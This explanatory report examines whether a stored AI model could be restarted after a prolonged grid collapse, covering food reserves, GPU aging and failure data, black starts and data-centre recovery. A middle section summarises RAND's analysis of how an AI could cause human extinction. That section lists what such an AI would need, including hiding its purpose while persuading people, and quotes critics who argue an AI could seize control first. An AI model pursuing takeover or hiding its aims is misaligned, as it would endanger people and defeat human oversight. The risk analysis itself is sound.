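World cereal stocks would cover about three and a half to four months of normal use, based on estimates by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which in recent seasons has put stocks at around 30 per cent of a year's use. People could live on these stocks for much longer if farmers slaughtered most livestock and everyone accepted a diet of grain, because normal use includes animal feed and fuel, and people directly eat less than half of the world's cereals.

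But a world average is a very poor guide to how long food would last in a particular city. China holds roughly half of the world's cereal stocks, and a country with none would have to import them during a disaster. Grain is stored in silos near farms and ports, often as whole kernels that need milling and cooking. City shops depend on deliveries several times a week, so their shelves could be empty within days even if the country had enough grain for a year.

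The United States has unusually large food reserves. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long they would last if every crop died at once and nobody could plant more. He added up the calories in stored crops, animal products and livestock, subtracted likely waste and spoilage, and assumed a ration of 2,100 kcal a day. The food would last 21 to 22 months if the crops died in September, just before most of the corn and soybean harvest, and almost 70 months if they died in December.

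Richards assumes that power, factories and roads all keep working, which a long blackout would prevent. His best replacement for farms, using natural gas to grow edible bacteria, also needs industry. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16 per cent of annual US gas production and 6 per cent of US electricity. The calculation is still useful for a blackout because it shows that the problem in the first year would be getting food to people, not running out of it.

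### Harvests without industry

A longer outage would also reduce harvests. Farmers need fuel for tractors, electricity for many irrigation pumps, and fertilisers and pesticides from factories. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much yields of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans would fall if a worldwide loss of electricity left farmers without any of these. The four crops together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

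The researchers divided the world into small grid cells and compared actual yields around 2010 with the inputs that farmers used in each cell, while allowing for temperature, moisture and soil. Their statistical model has the form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is an input or a local condition, such as nitrogen per hectare or the use of machinery, and each β measures the effect of its x. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, the effects on yield multiply. If losing either of two inputs cuts the yield by 30 per cent, losing both leaves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of the yield.

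They then recalculated yields with different inputs. In the first year, farmers have fuel but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no electric irrigation. From the second year, they have no fuel, factory fertiliser or pesticides, and work the land with draught animals.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
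| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in regions that use the most industrial inputs. In later years, yields fall by almost 48 per cent in North America and Oceania, and by about 44 per cent in Europe and South America. In Africa, where many farmers use few such inputs, they fall by about 26 per cent on average.

The real losses could well be worse. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out improved crop varieties for lack of data, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their estimated losses too small. They also assume that some transport still works and that tractors have diesel for a full year, because world stocks are larger than farming's annual needs. But waterworks, hospitals and lorries would need the same fuel. Replacing tractors with oxen also takes animals, equipment and skills that many farms no longer have.

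*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that most countries would also lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports after such a loss of infrastructure. The drop in imports would hurt a desert state that buys most of its food abroad far more than it would hurt a grain exporter.

A nuclear war could reduce harvests much further by putting soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In 2022, climate scientists led by Lili Xia calculated how different amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and light. They fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, then compared the remaining calories with what each country's people need. They concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, nearly all from famine. Even with the larger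 death toll, more than a billion people would remain alive.

The toll would also depend on how people responded, and the headline figures are based on little adaptation. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) reviews options such as moving crops to warmer places, growing seaweed, fishing more and giving people the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel. It also stresses the importance of maintaining international trade. Many of these measures would be much harder during a worldwide blackout.

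### Would a year without the grid kill 90 per cent of Americans?

The claim that most Americans would die within a year of an electromagnetic pulse attack goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Such a pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, and it can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel with this premise, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, and asked William Graham, chairman of a commission on electromagnetic pulse, whether it was realistic. Graham replied that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people. He thought that about 30 million, or 10 per cent, was probably in the range that could survive as a rural economy.

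Later writers often presented the 90 per cent figure as the commission's finding, but it was Graham's judgement, and he gave no calculation beyond a comparison with the past. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, before electricity. It could have supported more, since the population was growing by about 3 per cent a year and much less land was farmed than now.

The food studies don't support a 90 per cent death rate either. Stored food would last at least 21 months if people could get it. Moersdorf and colleagues expect North American harvests to fall by about half, but current harvests also feed livestock and supply exports and ethanol plants. For nine in ten people to die within a year, distribution, water and public order would have to fail almost everywhere and stay that way. That can't be ruled out, and in one respect modern Americans are worse off than those of 1860,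 most of whom lived on or near farms and had the tools and animals to work them. A year-long national blackout could kill millions, but no calculation supports the 90 per cent figure, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate.

### Why the species is harder to end than the person

Even if the 90 per cent claim were correct, more than 30 million Americans would survive, as would people in other countries. Roughly 700 million people worldwide have no electricity at home today, and many of them grow their own food without tractors or electric pumps. A worldwide grid failure would still hurt them, for example through the loss of medicines and imported grain, but they could get water the way they do now.

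People also recover in ways that a stored file can't. They heal, move to better places, learn to farm and have children. Population growth follows a simple formula:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

If only one person in 10,000 survived, about 820,000 people would remain. At 1 per cent growth a year, the population would take roughly 920 years to return to today's size. Most ordinary disks and tapes would decay long before then.

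In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widespread for AI to kill them all. They then tried to disprove it by looking at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

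They thought nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads. They considered engineered diseases a more plausible danger, because a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. But communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them too, since a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The third danger was industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable.

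RAND's team concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction by accident. It would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human support as society collapsed. A dormant model can do none of these things, and even a restarted one would have difficulty operating without human support.

Critics object that RAND considered only three methods of causing human extinction, although a system far more intelligent than people might find others. They also argue that RAND set the wrong test, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people, and the Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction as slowly as it liked, if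 it wanted to at all.

The objection about control is stronger. Humans could survive as a species without being able to resist, and scattered farmers might be unable to stop a machine they didn't know about. But this objection differs from the storage argument because it requires an AI that is already running and able to threaten people. RAND's reasoning answers the storage argument well, because a loss of power and supplies would have to reach every isolated community without anyone directing it.

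Human extinction is still possible. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. An event on that scale would do much more than cut off electricity, and it could destroy the computers too.

### What people can store

People can't go dormant, but they can store some of what they need. Dry grain and beans keep for many years in sealed containers, and about 225 kg of grain holds a year's energy for one person, though not a complete diet. Seeds last even longer if they are kept cold and dry. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds more than a million samples inside a mountain, where permafrost would keep them below freezing for a long time if the cooling failed. Someone would have to fetch the seeds, plant them and live on other food until the harvest.

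Frozen embryos come closest to a stored person. In 2025 a woman from Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo that had spent about 30 years in storage. Clinics must keep embryos at about −196 °C with liquid nitrogen, and a storage tank usually runs dry within weeks or months if nobody refills it. An embryo also needs a specialist to transfer it, a woman to carry it, and adults to look after the child for years.

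## How long computers stay usable, idle or running

A stored model is useless without a computer to run it, and computers age even with the power off. Chips in dry, sealed storage still work after about two decades, which is roughly as long as manufacturers have tested them. A data hall that nobody heats, dries or repairs would probably become unusable much sooner. Machines that stay on also wear out. In large clusters with published figures, about 3 to 9 per cent of GPUs develop a fault each year, although a restart clears many of these faults.

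### What ages with the power off

Components remain physically and chemically active on the shelf, as Passive Components' *How long term storage causes aging in electronic components* explains. Batteries usually fail first. Data halls use large ones to supply power until generators start. Lead-acid batteries lose a few per cent of their charge each month and are often ruined if they stay flat, so many would be useless after a year or two. Lithium batteries last longer but can also drain too far to recharge safely. A server can run without these backup batteries. Its clock has a coin-sized battery that lasts perhaps five to ten years, and someone could replace that or set the clock by hand.

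Capacitors are a more serious problem. They smooth the voltage inside a power supply, and many contain a liquid next to aluminium foil with a thin oxide coating. Without voltage, the oxide slowly degrades, and the liquid escapes through the seal over time. Switching on the power supply at full voltage after years of disuse can destroy these capacitors. A technician can often restore the oxide by raising the voltage gradually, but can't replace the lost liquid. GPU boards mostly use solid capacitors, which don't have this weakness.

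Solder joints crack when temperatures go up and down, because the metals and plastics around them expand by different amounts. An unheated building goes through such a cycle every day. Joints can also be bad from the start. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had about 20,000 connectors linking its GPUs to its main processors. Too much gold on the connectors' pins made the solder unstable, and it cracked. Oak Ridge Today reported that workers were re-soldering hundreds of connectors a week before the laboratory could accept the machine.

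Moisture is probably the biggest danger to idle electronics. A running chip's heat drives moisture away, but a chip that is off stays as damp as the air around it. In one long-term storage trial, eight of 1,200 plastic-packaged chips failed their electrical tests because exposed aluminium contacts had corroded. Seven of the eight had been on a ship. The failure rate was less than 1 per cent, but an AI server contains thousands of parts, many of which have to work.

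Many of the newest AI servers use a liquid coolant, usually water mixed with glycol. A common mixture freezes at around −10 °C and can split the pipes. In milder weather, the additives that prevent corrosion run out and bacteria grow in the still liquid. The resulting debris can block the channels, often much narrower than a millimetre, in the metal plates that cool the GPUs.

The building may fail before the computers do. Roofs leak, and frozen sprinkler pipes burst. In September 2025 a lithium battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public systems offline even though firefighters responded.

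### Sealed spares and abandoned halls

The longest tests of stored chips come mostly from companies that make or sell them. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues examined chips that their employer, Texas Instruments, had stored for 10 to 20 years. The reseller AERI summarizes Texas Instruments' research in *Texas Instruments White Paper*, which describes tests of reliability, packaging and how well the contacts took solder on 56 batches up to 21 years old. The distributor DigiKey reports in *Testing Confirms that Component Reliability Remains With Proper Long-Term Storage* that properly stored parts kept working for well over 21 years.

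These companies benefit if customers accept old stock, but the physics also supports their results. Biddle, Texas Instruments' reliability manager for military and aerospace products, states in *Datecode Selectivity & Shelf Life of Hermetic Packages* that nothing intrinsic degrades an unpowered chip in an airtight package under normal conditions. GPUs don't come in airtight packages, so the claim applies to them only if something else keeps them dry, such as a sealed bag with a drying agent.

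Storage in ordinary rooms is a harder test. In *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, Madsen (2008) assessed the solderability, moisture sensitivity and silicon surface of chips from uncontrolled indoor storage. He did so because the industry was scrapping large numbers of devices solely for having spent two years on a shelf. But a warehouse in normal use still has a sound roof and people who would notice a leak.

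Nearly all this evidence is about loose chips not yet soldered to a board. A complete server also has capacitors, connectors, fans and cooling plates, and we can infer little about how long these last from a chip that has lasted 20 years in a bag. Good data on idle equipment is also scarce. *Long-term dormant storage of microelectronic components* (1979) reviewed a storage test of two types of device and concluded that the data were too poor to show any effect of ageing. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Studies look at long-term aging of electronics in nuclear weapons*, a 30-year programme that began in 2006, and so has about ten years left, would provide the first real-time data on how electronics age inside a warhead.

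A spare server in a sealed, dry container might start after 20 years with little more than a new clock battery and some work on its power supply. In an abandoned hall, the same server might do nearly as well if the climate were cool and dry and the roof stayed intact. In a humid city, condensation could form on it within the first year, and a roof leak above the rack could ruin it at any time. A large data centre contains thousands of servers, though, so survivors could combine working parts from many damaged ones.

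People have restarted much older computers. The Harwell Dekatron, also known as the WITCH, first ran in 1951 at Britain's atomic research establishment and was later used to teach students in Wolverhampton until 1973. A museum in Birmingham then displayed it until 1997, when it went into storage. Volunteers at the National Museum of Computing began restoring it in 2009 and restarted it in November 2012, 39 years after it was retired.

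The WITCH shows that a computer can be made to work again after decades of disuse, but it was unusually easy to repair. Its relays and gas-filled tubes are large enough to see and replace one at a time. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors in a single package, and no volunteer could repair them individually. Restorers would have to replace whole modules, so they would need spares. Restoring the WITCH also took three years in a country with electricity, shops and documentation.

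### Wear in operation

The best-known figures on GPU failures come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists everything that unexpectedly interrupted the training of a language model on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. There were 419 such interruptions, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from the memory attached to them. (The paper gives the 148 as 30.1 per cent of the total. It is actually 35.3 per cent, and only 148 makes the listed counts add up to 419.) The yearly rate is:

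(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.091

That is about 9 per cent per GPU per year, or 6 per cent without the memory faults. These rates include interruptions that may not have permanently disabled the GPU. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Automated systems handled the rest, and some of the GPUs presumably went back to work.

Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. GPU memory caused 22.9 per cent of the newer interruptions and faulty GPU computation 7.4 per cent, so the rate for the two together is about 3.2 per cent per GPU per year. Some faults in the category for devices on the server's internal connections were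 also GPU faults, and counting all of that category would raise the rate to as much as 5 per cent.

Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement to earlier work on particular faults and "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", so it doesn't necessarily mean that GPUs have become more durable. Removing weak GPUs lowers the failure rate of those that remain, but a survivor with one server has few to spare.

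Other operators' failure rates are roughly similar. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a 3,000-GPU cluster that at its best averaged 56.6 hours between failures of all kinds, or about 5 per cent per GPU per year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many faults need repair by the manufacturer. If those percentages are for eight-GPU servers, the rate per GPU is at most 3 to 8 per cent a year, since some of the faults would be in other parts.

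Resetting the GPU or rebooting the server clears many faults, but someone has to notice them first. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. Delta's staff also replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to repair their own memory. Even with this maintenance, Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need 5 to 20 per cent extra GPUs to cover failures.

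The studies disagree about which part of a GPU is weakest. On Delta, memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, but it was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's newer data. This may be partly because Cui and colleagues mostly analysed an older generation of GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Nvidia's H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100.

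The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge provides the longest large record of GPU failures. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. By the time Titan closed in 2019, 4,220 of them (21.8 per cent) had failed through either an uncorrectable memory error or a lost connection to the main processor, both of which often led to replacement. Lost connections were most common when GPUs were about 3.5 years old, so the failure rate was not constant.

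The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer* reports that as Titan entered its third year, its director considered fears of mass GPU failure unfounded. But in 2016, GPUs began to fail because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding into silver sulfide, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Heat and heavy use made failure more likely. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, shows that GPUs at the top of each cabinet, furthest from the cold air, survived less well than those at the bottom.

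The research paper behind the laboratory's account, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. Dividing the 4,220 failures by that total gives an average failure rate of roughly 4 per cent a year across the whole machine. The rate was higher in some years than in others, and Titan needed three rounds of rework to run for nearly seven years.

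| Evidence | GPUs | What the figure counts | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | GPU and memory faults that interrupted training | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | The same | 3.2% |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 3,000 | Failures of any kind, best period | 5% |
| Titan | more than 30,000 over its life | Failures that often led to replacement | roughly 4% |

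The share of GPUs that fail permanently each year matters most for a long disruption, but no large operator in these sources publishes it. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous compilation, estimates it at between 2.5 and 6 per cent. That range is plausible given the table, but it is a guess based on much the same evidence.

### Do GPUs last five to seven years?

AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years, but the failure data don't show a cut-off at that age. At a constant failure rate of 9 per cent a year, half the GPUs would still work after 7.7 years, and at 3.2 per cent half would last almost 22 years. On Titan, where the failure rate varied, a GPU's position made a large difference to how long it lasted. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the survival curves for the bottom, best-cooled section of each cabinet as showing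 that more than 90 per cent of GPUs in the coolest positions were still working after six years, compared with just over 60 per cent in the warmest.

Goedecke also cites less systematic evidence. Google says eight-year-old AI chips of its own design are still in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Both companies have a commercial interest in long lifetimes, and neither statement includes the number of chips that failed.

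Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years. Goedecke traces the quote to an anonymous investor's screenshot, apparently from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews. The Titan data are much better evidence and contradict the claim, at least for GPUs of Titan's time.

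The five-to-seven-year figure is close to the period over which companies write off the cost of their servers. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* takes server lifespans partly from companies' accounting disclosures, and other cost estimates may do the same. Owners replace working GPUs because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, which is why Oak Ridge retired Titan. Survivors of a disaster could not buy newer GPUs, so they would keep the old ones until they broke. For them, five to seven years is too pessimistic as a limit on the hardware, but it is a reasonable warning about how long a large cluster can run without spare parts.

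### Running one server for 50 years

Suppose that survivors want to keep a single eight-GPU server running for 50 years using GPUs salvaged from a data centre. As a cautious assumption, let every fault in the Llama 3 data be permanent, and let GPUs fail at the same constant rate whether they are working or waiting. The number left after t years is then:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−0.09t)

The survivors must start with about 720 GPUs (8 × e^4.5) for eight to remain after 50 years. That is 90 servers, a small part of one large data hall. Starting with 720 would leave eight only on average, so they would need about 1,200 for a 95 per cent chance of having at least eight left.

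The survivors would need far fewer GPUs if sealed storage kept the spares from aging at all, because they would only have to replace GPUs that fail in the server. Eight GPUs failing at 9 per cent a year would have 8 × 0.09 × 50, or 36, failures in 50 years, so 44 GPUs, including the original eight, would be enough on average.

| Yearly failure rate | Years | GPUs needed if spares age as fast as working GPUs | GPUs needed if sealed spares don't age |
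|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 9% | 50 | 720 | 44 |
| 3.2% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 3.2% | 50 | 40 | 21 |

A model that needs more GPUs needs proportionally more spares. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, too little to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights. Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators for that model, which raises the figure of 720 to about 5,800.

The constant failure rate is the weakest assumption, because most machines fail more often as they age. If the failure rate rose in proportion to age, with half of the GPUs still failing within 7.7 years, only about one GPU in five trillion would last 50 years, and no stockpile that aged this way could be large enough. If the spares were sealed and didn't age in storage, the requirement would rise only from 44 to about 54. A 50-year plan therefore depends almost entirely on whether the spares age in storage, and nobody has tested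 modern GPU boards for anywhere near that long.

Other server parts, including network cards, disks, power supplies and processors, caused 21 interruptions in the Llama 3 data. This is a rate of about 7 per cent per server per year, or three to four faults per server in 50 years. Those servers were fairly new, so the count leaves out parts that wear out later. A fan with a typical rated life of 70,000 hours lasts eight years, so a server running for 50 years would need about six sets of fans.

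Large installations also strain their own electrical equipment. When thousands of GPUs pause or start together, a data centre's power demand can change by tens of megawatts, as Meta noticed while training Llama 3. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that these swings now damage the facilities. A single server would avoid this problem.

The calculation also leaves out labour. Someone has to work out which GPU has failed, remove its cooling plate, fit a replacement and check that it works. Meta's automation could avoid most of this during a training run by moving the training job to standby machines, but the owner of a single server has no standby machines.

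The table below gives the part most likely to fail first in each situation. "Measured" means tests or operating records cover that period, and "inferred" means the entry is based on how the part ages. Every entry for 50 years is inferred.

| Time | Sealed server in dry storage | Server in an abandoned hall | Server in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Probably nothing (inferred) | Backup batteries, then anything that leaks or frost reaches (inferred) | GPU or its memory (measured, though many faults clear after a restart) |
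| 10 years | Clock battery, then capacitors in the power supply (inferred); loose chips still work (measured) | Connectors and circuit boards, through damp and corrosion (inferred) | GPU or its memory (measured for nearly seven years on Titan, inferred after that); fans (inferred) |
| 50 years | Capacitors in the power supply (inferred) | The building, and most of the equipment with it (inferred) | Every original fan and most or all of the original GPUs (inferred) |

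## The steps of restarting a stored model

To restart a model from a readable copy of its weights on a working server, someone has to supply power and cooling, start the machines, find software that matches the model, decrypt the weights if necessary, load and check them, and connect the model to whatever it is meant to work on. This might take an hour or two on a server that was running the same model before the power failed. If the weights are encrypted and the key is lost, the model cannot be restarted from that copy.

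### Finding a copy

Getting the weights onto the server requires a drive with an undamaged copy, a computer with the right socket, and software that can read the drive's file system. This takes no time if the copy is already inside the server. Copying the 0.594 TB of Kimi K2 Thinking from a portable hard disk that reads 200 MB a second would take about 50 minutes.

A closed model's weights, which its developer doesn't publish, are harder to retrieve. Large companies usually keep such files in storage systems that split each file across many drives and keep a separate index of where the pieces are. A single drive therefore holds only fragments of many files. Nobody can read the weights until the storage system is running, which requires power, cooling and a network.

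### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it generates anything, and it normally powers them from the grid. After a complete shutdown the grid has no electricity, so operators have to restore the system without an outside supply, which is called a black start.

Grid operators begin with plants that can start without outside power, usually hydroelectric stations or gas turbines with a battery or diesel generator. The first plant sends power to a larger one, which can then start its pumps and fans. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks because supply has to match demand at every moment. If too many customers come back at once, the generators slow down and protective switches disconnect customers again. Operators build up several separate islands of working grid this way, and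 join two only when their voltage, frequency and timing match.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that a line from France restored power to the first substation at 12:43. France later supplied up to 2 gigawatts (GW) and Morocco 0.9 GW.

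Spain had eight black-start islands working by 15:30, although some of the first attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Linnert and colleagues report that about 51 per cent of Spanish demand was back by 23:00. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and the Spanish one at 04:00. By 07:00, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse, Red Eléctrica was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand.

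This is a best case for such a large area, because the equipment was largely intact and the staff were at work. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to problems such as poor voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting. Some units designed for a black start still failed to start, and operators had trouble communicating with local networks and large customers, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, which reports on the final investigation. The investigators want mandatory black-start tests every three years, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

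Spain also had neighbours with power, which a country in a wider blackout would not. Portugal is a better guide to that situation because it relied mainly on its own gas and hydroelectric plants, though a link to Spain helped in the south. It took about twelve hours to restore power. Neither country's experience can be used to estimate how long a grid with burnt-out transformers would take to recover, since a large replacement can take a year or more to arrive even when the factories are working.

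### One server on a generator

The owner of a single server can skip the black start, because a local generator doesn't need the grid. NVIDIA's *DGX H200* lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight GPUs. A small diesel generator can supply that much, and so can a solar array with batteries. A diesel generator starts from its own battery, and if that is flat, one from a lorry or car may work. With a suitable generator and fuel on site, this step might take an hour.

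The power also has to be steady. A server's demand can jump by several kilowatts when its GPUs start work, and the voltage of a small generator may dip in response. If the dip shuts the server down, it has to load the model again. A generator with spare capacity, or a battery between the generator and the server, reduces the risk.

Fuel is likely to be the harder problem. A small generator produces roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from a litre of diesel, so a 10 kW server would use almost 70 litres a day. In the Iberian blackout, fuel ran short within hours, although there was plenty in the country, because filling stations had no electricity and tankers could not get through the traffic jams (Beck Peccoz, 2025, *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*). A small data centre in Madrid took fuel from its employees' cars for its only generator, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power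 came back.

Most of the main data centres kept running during the blackout. But hours into it, the backup diesel generators at one of them began to fail, cutting power to part of the building, according to Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out*. BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025) reports that standby generators typically run for 24 to 48 hours, depending on fuel. A second or third day without fuel deliveries would probably have shut down many more data centres.

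### The energy of 98 people

A server's electricity use is easier to picture next to the food energy that people need. The aid agencies' planning figure of 2,100 kilocalories a day converts as follows:

server: 10 kW × 24 hours = 240 kWh a day

person: 2,100 kcal × 4,184 joules per kcal ÷ 3,600,000 joules per kWh ≈ 2.44 kWh a day

240 ÷ 2.44 ≈ 98 people

The server therefore uses as much energy as about 98 people get from food, not counting cooling. NVIDIA specifies 1.2 megawatts (MW) for one unit of a large cluster, which is as much as about 11,800 people get from food.

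The server competes with other uses of fuel, of which pumping water is probably the most important. Switching it on doesn't take meals from 98 people, because people can't eat diesel. A pump that wastes half its energy uses about 0.27 kWh to lift a cubic metre of water by 50 metres. The server's 240 kWh would lift about 880 cubic metres, enough to give almost 59,000 people the standard minimum of 15 litres a day.

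Survivors with one generator would therefore have a strong reason to run the pump first. They could do both, since the server doesn't have to stay on. An hour of questions a day would take about 10 kWh, roughly the energy in a day's food for four people, plus whatever the server used while starting up.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In a closed room with 50 cubic metres of air, 10 kW would warm the air by 10 °C in about a minute if the walls and furniture absorbed no heat. They do absorb some, but an unventilated room would still quickly get too hot. NVIDIA gives an operating range of 5 to 30 °C for the DGX H100, the previous model of the same server. GPUs slow down when they overheat and eventually switch off.

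In a cool climate, the owner of an air-cooled server could open the building and let the server's fans draw in outside air. About half a cubic metre of air per second would carry away 10 kW if the air warmed by 15 °C as it passed through. The preparation might take minutes, though the air should be fairly clean, and moisture from warm, damp air can condense on a cold server. A liquid-cooled cluster is much harder to restore. Technicians have to check the pipes for leaks, replace old coolant, and restart the pumps and the equipment that releases the heat outdoors. This could take days even if nothing has frozen or corroded.

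### Booting the machines

A large server can take ten minutes to boot, mostly because it tests its memory and other hardware. A single server with the model on its own disk needs no network, but a cluster needs one, and its operators have to start its parts in the right order.

NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration* gives the startup order for one family of its racks. Staff first check that the rack has power and that its ordinary network switches and management services are working. They then start the switches that connect the GPUs to one another, and then the computers containing the GPUs. If the computers start too early, the connections may not work properly and staff may have to restart the computers. SambaNova's *Power management*, a manual from another maker of AI hardware, warns that the wrong order can also damage equipment.

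The network then needs services that translate names into addresses, synchronise clocks and check who is logging in. These services can depend on one another in a circle. When Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres from the internet in October 2021, the fault also disabled many of the tools its engineers normally used for repairs. The outage lasted about six hours, even though every machine was intact and the engineers were available.

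### Ninety-five days in Daejeon

Recovery took much longer after the fire at South Korea's state data centre in Daejeon, which started on 26 September 2025 during work on the centre's backup batteries. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), state auditors found that unlicensed subcontractors had not switched off power to the battery rack. The fire destroyed 96 government systems. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution because the fire had disrupted temperature and humidity control.

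The restart followed much the same order as the steps above. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* describes the first two days. Workers removed the burnt batteries and had the air conditioning and humidity control running by 5:30 on 28 September. By 7:00 they had restarted more than half of the network equipment and 763 of 767 core security devices. The government planned to restart the undamaged systems next, in sequence.

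Progress slowed at that point, and on 2 October only 110 of the 647 systems were back, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. One reason was that specialist cleaners had to take equipment apart, remove dust from the fire and test the machines, a job that the government at first expected to take two weeks. The systems at Daejeon were all running again by 14 November, as Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed* reports. The recovery ended on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, with the last of 13 systems that the government had moved to a centre in Daegu, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. By then the official total had risen to 709 systems.

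G-Drive, where officials stored their working files, permanently lost about 858 TB because it had no backup. Jeong (2025), in *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available*, writes that the fire erased the files of some 750,000 civil servants, while the government counted 125,000 actual users. The larger number probably includes everyone entitled to use the drive. The loss averages about 7 GB for each of the 125,000 users, which is plausible for an allowance of 30 GB. Many final reports and approved documents survived in another system. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including social costs.

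The recovery took three months even though the country around the data centre had power, money, specialists and other data centres. A wider disaster would remove much of that help. But a stored model is in some ways easier to recover than a government's computer systems. Officials' files change every day, so their backups need regular updates, whereas finished weights don't change. Weights also take up less space. The 858 TB that nobody had backed up would hold 550 copies of Kimi K3. A developer with one current copy in another city would not lose its model to a fire like this one.

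South Korea's government now aims to restore its most important systems within an hour of a disaster. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that 76 of them will have backup systems at separate data centres. These backups are a good defence against a fire, but offer little protection if every centre loses power for longer than its generators can run.

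### Software that matches the model

Running a model from a file of weights on a GPU requires several layers of software. The driver lets the operating system use the GPU. The inference software carries out the model's calculations in the right order. The tokenizer converts text into numbers, one for each word-piece, and converts the model's output back into text. The settings specify, among other things, how the software marks where a user's message begins and ends.

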